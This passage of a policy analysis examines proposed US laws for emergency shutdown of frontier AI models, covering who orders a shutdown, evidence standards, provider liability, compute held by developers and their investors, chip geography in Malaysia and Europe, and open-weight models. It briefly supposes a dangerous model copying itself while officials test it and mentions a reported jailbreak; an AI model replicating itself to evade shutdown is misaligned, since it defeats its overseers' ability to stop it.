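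Opponents can argue that there are already ways to stop a dangerous model. Developers can turn off their own services, cloud companies can suspend customers under their contracts, and prosecutors can ask a court for an injunction. A new power is useful only in cases that these methods miss. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, lawmakers cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough on their own. This argument is persuasive for cases where a developer misjudges an alert. It also suggests that an emergency power should reach hosts, because developers can already turn off the copies they control.

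#### Who decides, and on what evidence?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off, and when it would be justified. The two House bills differ on who would give the order. CISA is used to handling cyberattacks on infrastructure, while the Commerce Department already has CAISI's testers. Each department would need the other's knowledge in an emergency.

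The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security to advise the Commerce Secretary on orders, but the Secretary could ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the official's many other duties, including licensing outside assessors, reviewing incident reports and revising the thresholds, and argues that the bill does little to establish an office able to do it all. An understaffed office might rely on the developer's own account of the danger, or on a competitor's, as happened when Amazon reported the flaw in Anthropic's model.

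The bill's rule on technical evidence is also easy to avoid. Before making its final finding, Commerce must apply any methods it has published for assessing the risk, but if it has published none, it need not carry out a technical assessment. Congress could require the department to publish methods by a fixed date.

Waiting for very strong evidence is dangerous because a system can copy itself while officials test it. A sensible law would require less evidence for a brief, reversible order than for a long one. A confirmed attack from particular machines might justify disconnecting them for a day, but keeping a model offline for three months should require evidence about the model itself. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, but its first stage, at 45 days, is still long.

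#### Hospitals and firms that depend on the model

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. The House bills would not usually apply to such software directly, because its maker would be too small. But if the software ran on a frontier model, a shutdown order to the model's developer could still disable it, and the doctors might get no warning.

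The AI Kill Switch Act partly accounts for this. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and could require developers to be able to move dependent services to an older model. But an older model would not help if it had the same flaw or if the hospital had never tested its software with it. The warning to users would also come after the order, and only to the extent practicable.

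A narrower order could help more. For example, Commerce might block a model's use for computer security work while leaving prescription checks running. But a developer that cannot tell which of its customers are hospitals will struggle to spare them, just as Anthropic could not spare its American users in June.

#### Protection for a provider that obeys

Neither House bill would give immunity or compensation to a company that obeyed an order. If a customer sued, a developer or provider that had received a clear order would probably have a good defence, since American contract law often excuses a company when a government order prevents it from fulfilling a contract. The company would still have to pay its legal costs.

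A host is in a worse position because it may not know whether an order binds it. Suppose Microsoft heard that Commerce had restricted one of OpenAI's models. If it kept the machines running, it might be acting "in concert" and face a fine of $10 million a day. If it disconnected them and a court later decided that the order did not cover those machines, OpenAI could claim for its losses. A host that acted on a hospital's warning before the government had issued any order would be even more exposed to liability.

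Under the US Stored Communications Act, customers cannot sue a provider for handing over information in accordance with a warrant or court order. A shutdown law could likewise protect a provider that disconnects the specified machines in good faith, as Australian law does. The protection could extend to a short emergency disconnection without an order, if the provider has confirmed evidence of an attack and tells the government at once.

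Immunity for providers should have limits, because a company that cannot be sued has less reason to be careful. It should not cover a provider that disconnected an entire building because it had lost track of which racks belonged to the customer. Immunity also would not help bystanders, such as a hospital whose servers are in the next rack, that are harmed by a shutdown that benefits everyone else. A public fund could compensate them. Compensating the developer is harder to justify when its own model caused the emergency, but the case is much stronger if the order turns out to have been a mistake.

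## Computing that provider duties do not reach

Orders to a host and the records it keeps are most useful when the host is a separate company with no reason to protect the developer. But much frontier AI runs on machines owned by the developer or one of its investors. Other machines are in countries that collect little information about them, and some models need so little hardware that no provider would notice them.

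### Developers that own their data centres

Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five leading US developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | Who owns most of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Outside cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Outside cloud companies |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | Meta |
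| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceXAI |

The three developers that mostly use their own or their parent company's machines account for 52% of the total. This figure is uncertain, mainly because nobody outside Google and Meta knows exactly how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other work. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share could be as low as 36% or as high as 70%.

These five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably runs recommender systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Some of this other compute belongs to the same companies. Google, for example, owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, and DeepMind probably used less than half of them. Google could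 therefore move chips from ranking videos to training a frontier model without signing a contract or paying an outside provider.

The proposal to apply provider duties to in-house computing would treat DeepMind as a customer of Google's data centres. The division that runs the machines would record how many chips DeepMind used and for how long, and report any training run above the legal threshold. The law could make a named manager personally liable for false reports, which might deter some of them, but the manager would still work under the same chief executive as the people training the model.

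An outside auditor could check the reports, but total usage would not reveal much. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million of Google's H100 equivalents were running. A 116-day training run on 25,000 H100s would use about 0.6% of that capacity, so an auditor who could account for 99% of Google's chip-hours might still miss it.

The auditor should instead examine the records of the software that assigns jobs to machines, because few jobs need 25,000 chips working together. Google controls those records too, so the auditor would have to check them against readings from independent measuring devices on a random sample of machines. The regulator should also choose the auditor, for the same reasons as under a licensing law. This is probably the best available remedy, but it's much more intrusive than asking Microsoft for OpenAI's bills.

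This gap may shrink. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate, their share would double in two and a half years. If the two developers kept renting, more frontier computing would take place on other companies' machines.

SpaceXAI has also agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A competitor has less reason than a parent company to hide a developer's violations, though it might exaggerate them.

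### Providers that own part of their customers

Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, down from about 27% a year earlier, and received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI that quarter, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). After Anthropic's stock market listing in November, Amazon was to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon also has about 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

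If a host that has invested in the developer does not count as independent, the share of frontier AI compute with an independent host is much smaller. At the end of 2025, one Indiana campus owned by Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, held around 500,000 H100 equivalents for Anthropic, about 8% of what the five developers used. Another 52% was on in-house machines, so at least 60% of the five developers' compute was on machines owned by the developer, its parent company or an investor. The true figure must be higher, because this leaves out everything Microsoft hosts for OpenAI.

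Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. This limits their influence over the company, but they still lose money if its value falls. A one-dollar change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Fines at the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day would take about 190 days to cost Amazon as much as a one-dollar fall in the share price.

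Amazon's cloud contract with Anthropic may make Amazon more willing to report Anthropic than to disconnect it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and must pay even for capacity it does not use, so Amazon would probably keep most of this income if it reported a training run and the regulator stopped the run. But Anthropic can cancel the contract if Amazon commits a material breach, and it might argue that a mistaken disconnection was one.

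Amazon's report of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 is some evidence that an investor will report a company it partly owns. But Amazon also sells competing models, so it may have had mixed motives. Telling officials about a flaw its own researchers found is also different from handing over a customer's usage records.

Regular audits could reduce the conflict of interest. The regulator could pay for them with a levy on all large providers and have the auditor compare the provider's bills with the developer's payments and job records. The auditor would need to examine individual bills, because even a large training run can be a small share of the total. At $3 per chip-hour, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $200 million, which is 2% of what Microsoft received from OpenAI in one quarter.

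Penalties should also grow with the size of the provider. The maximum fine in the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is 10% of worldwide turnover. For Microsoft, that would be about $37 billion at its current rate of sales, enough to matter to the company. Banning hosts from investing in the developers they serve would remove one source of the conflict, but it would force companies to sell very large investments, and Microsoft would still depend on OpenAI as a customer.

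### Countries with few AI chips

A government can most easily give orders to the operators of data centres on its own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map where cloud customers could rent AI chips. In October 2023, they used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list every "cloud region", a group of connected data centres in one area. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the results.

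They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. Nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Chips available | Countries |
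|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suitable for training | United States, China and 15 others |
| Compute South | Only the older V100, more suitable for inference | 13 |
| Compute Desert | None from these six companies | All the rest |

A government in the Compute North could require an audit before a developer trains a model at a local data centre. A government in the Compute South could control which models run there but would have little influence over how developers train them. Wealthy countries in the Desert might build their own data centres or pressure governments that host the machines, but poorer ones have few such options.

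The census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with ten H100s counts the same as one with 10,000. It also leaves out private clusters and Google's own chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think including the number of chips would make the American lead look even larger.

The global distribution of computing has also changed a lot since 2023. The census found only one cloud region in Malaysia, and its best chip dated from 2017. By November 2026, Malaysia had 55 data centres in operation and had approved another 62, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. Not all of these are for AI, but a country can become an important host within a few years.

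Countries that host only inference matter more for incident response than for overseeing training. Developers can send a training job to another continent with little loss of speed, but they prefer to run services such as voice assistants near the users. A dangerous model could therefore be running in a country that had no part in training it. Governments could prepare by keeping registers of data centres and agreeing in advance how to pass on urgent requests. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

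#### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia announced a broader disclosure duty in November 2026. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said companies planning data centres would have to disclose who operates them, where they are, and how many GPUs they bring into the country. They would also have to report their electricity use. The plan covers only GPUs subject to US export controls, and The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that the government expects to introduce a data centre bill in 2027.

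Johari has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally, and then smuggled them abroad. The government hopes power use will help reveal such smuggling, but *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* (Tom's Hardware) argues that power cannot show how many chips a site contains, because chips do not always draw their rated power and other equipment also uses electricity. For example, 10,000 B200s rated at 1,000 watts each would draw 10 megawatts at full power. If the chips at the site drew 8 megawatts, all 10,000 might be running at 80% power, or the operator might have shipped 2,000 of them to China.

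Power readings could still expose a site that declared 10,000 chips and used almost no electricity. To catch smaller losses, Malaysia would need to record serial numbers and inspect the chips, but Johari has not said whether the law will require either.

The plan is also weak on identifying customers. Malaysia does not require data centres to reveal their end users, and Johari's ministry does not yet have details of customers based in China. Tom's Hardware reports that operators would have to identify their "hyperscale" customers, which might not include a small company renting on behalf of someone else. An analyst told The Straits Times that colocation operators may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The law would work better if it also applied to the tenants that own the chips and required them to identify their customers.

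#### European computing

Some European governments and companies want computing on their own territory, partly because they cannot send some of their data to the United States. The census found 11 regions with AI chips in the European Union, only one of which offered H100s. A group of European governments also funds LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with 11,912 AMD GPUs. LUMI is large, but it has fewer than half as many chips as the 25,000 in the example of a 116-day training run.

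Moving work from American clouds to European ones would reduce what the US government could learn from providers but not necessarily weaken oversight. European officials would have a clearer right to inspect the machines, and the AI Act already gives them a reason to ask about large training runs. An American-owned data centre in Europe is subject to both European and US law, since the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American police seek data that American companies hold abroad.

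### Do strict duties drive customers to laxer hosts?

If only one government imposed strict duties, its providers could lose customers to countries with looser rules. The best evidence is a report in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Chinese developers turned to data centres in Southeast Asia when they could not import advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that people in the industry estimate about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

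However, these customers were avoiding a ban, not a duty to identify themselves. A developer that cannot buy chips at home has to find them elsewhere, but one that only has to name its owners may decide that moving is not worth the trouble. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been a better test, but it never took effect.

Early reactions to the November 2026 rule on foreign rentals do not suggest a mass departure from Malaysia. A property consultant in Johor, the country's main data centre hub, told The Straits Times that capital had become "more selective" but had not fled. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to remain strong and shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. People who follow property and construction companies made these forecasts within weeks of the rule. The forecasts concern investment in Malaysia, so they do not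 show where the country's Chinese customers will go.

Kenanga's analysts also suggest that American cloud companies may build in Malaysia if they face restrictions on building at home. This is evidence that companies move in response to rules, although these rules concern construction rather than customer checks.

A frontier developer would find it harder than a small customer would to leave for another host. Few hosts can supply 25,000 advanced chips, even though the developer could send its training job almost anywhere. Nvidia already sets conditions for its cloud partners, so a host with very lax rules might struggle to get that many chips.

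Relocation therefore seems a serious risk when a law denies customers computing altogether, and a smaller one when it requires records from a few very large customers. The best protection is for the main host countries to adopt similar duties. A host government can follow another country's lead quickly. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host or serve them.

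### Models that anyone can download

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models with downloadable weights have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, and compares the gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a government keeps a closed model off the market because of a dangerous ability, a downloadable model may soon have the same ability.

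Running such a model takes little hardware by frontier standards. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them could hold that model, and a single chip could hold a 35-gigabyte model. The eight-chip server has about 1% of the capacity that requires a licence under the November rule, and its user would look like an ordinary small customer to the provider.

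Chip licences do not solve this problem either. A government cannot license every computer able to run a small model, and the weights can cross a border over the internet without any chips moving.

Provider duties still apply during training, because training takes a large cluster whether or not the developer later publishes the weights. A regulator that learned of the training run could require tests for dangerous abilities before publication. Such tests matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published. But the regulator can require them only if the developer or its provider is within its reach, and a foreign developer with its own data centre may not be.

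Providers also become useful again if someone wants to run the model at scale. A criminal can attack one hospital from a single server, but attacking thousands of organisations at once would probably take many rented or stolen machines. Light identity checks and a contact point for victims would help with those machines.

The most practical remedy for hacking abilities is to find and fix flaws in widely used software in the months before a comparable model becomes downloadable. Developers can help by giving closed models to trusted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Four months may be enough to update a web browser, but probably not all the old equipment in a hospital. There is no similar fix if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so the government would have to prevent the developer from publishing the weights.
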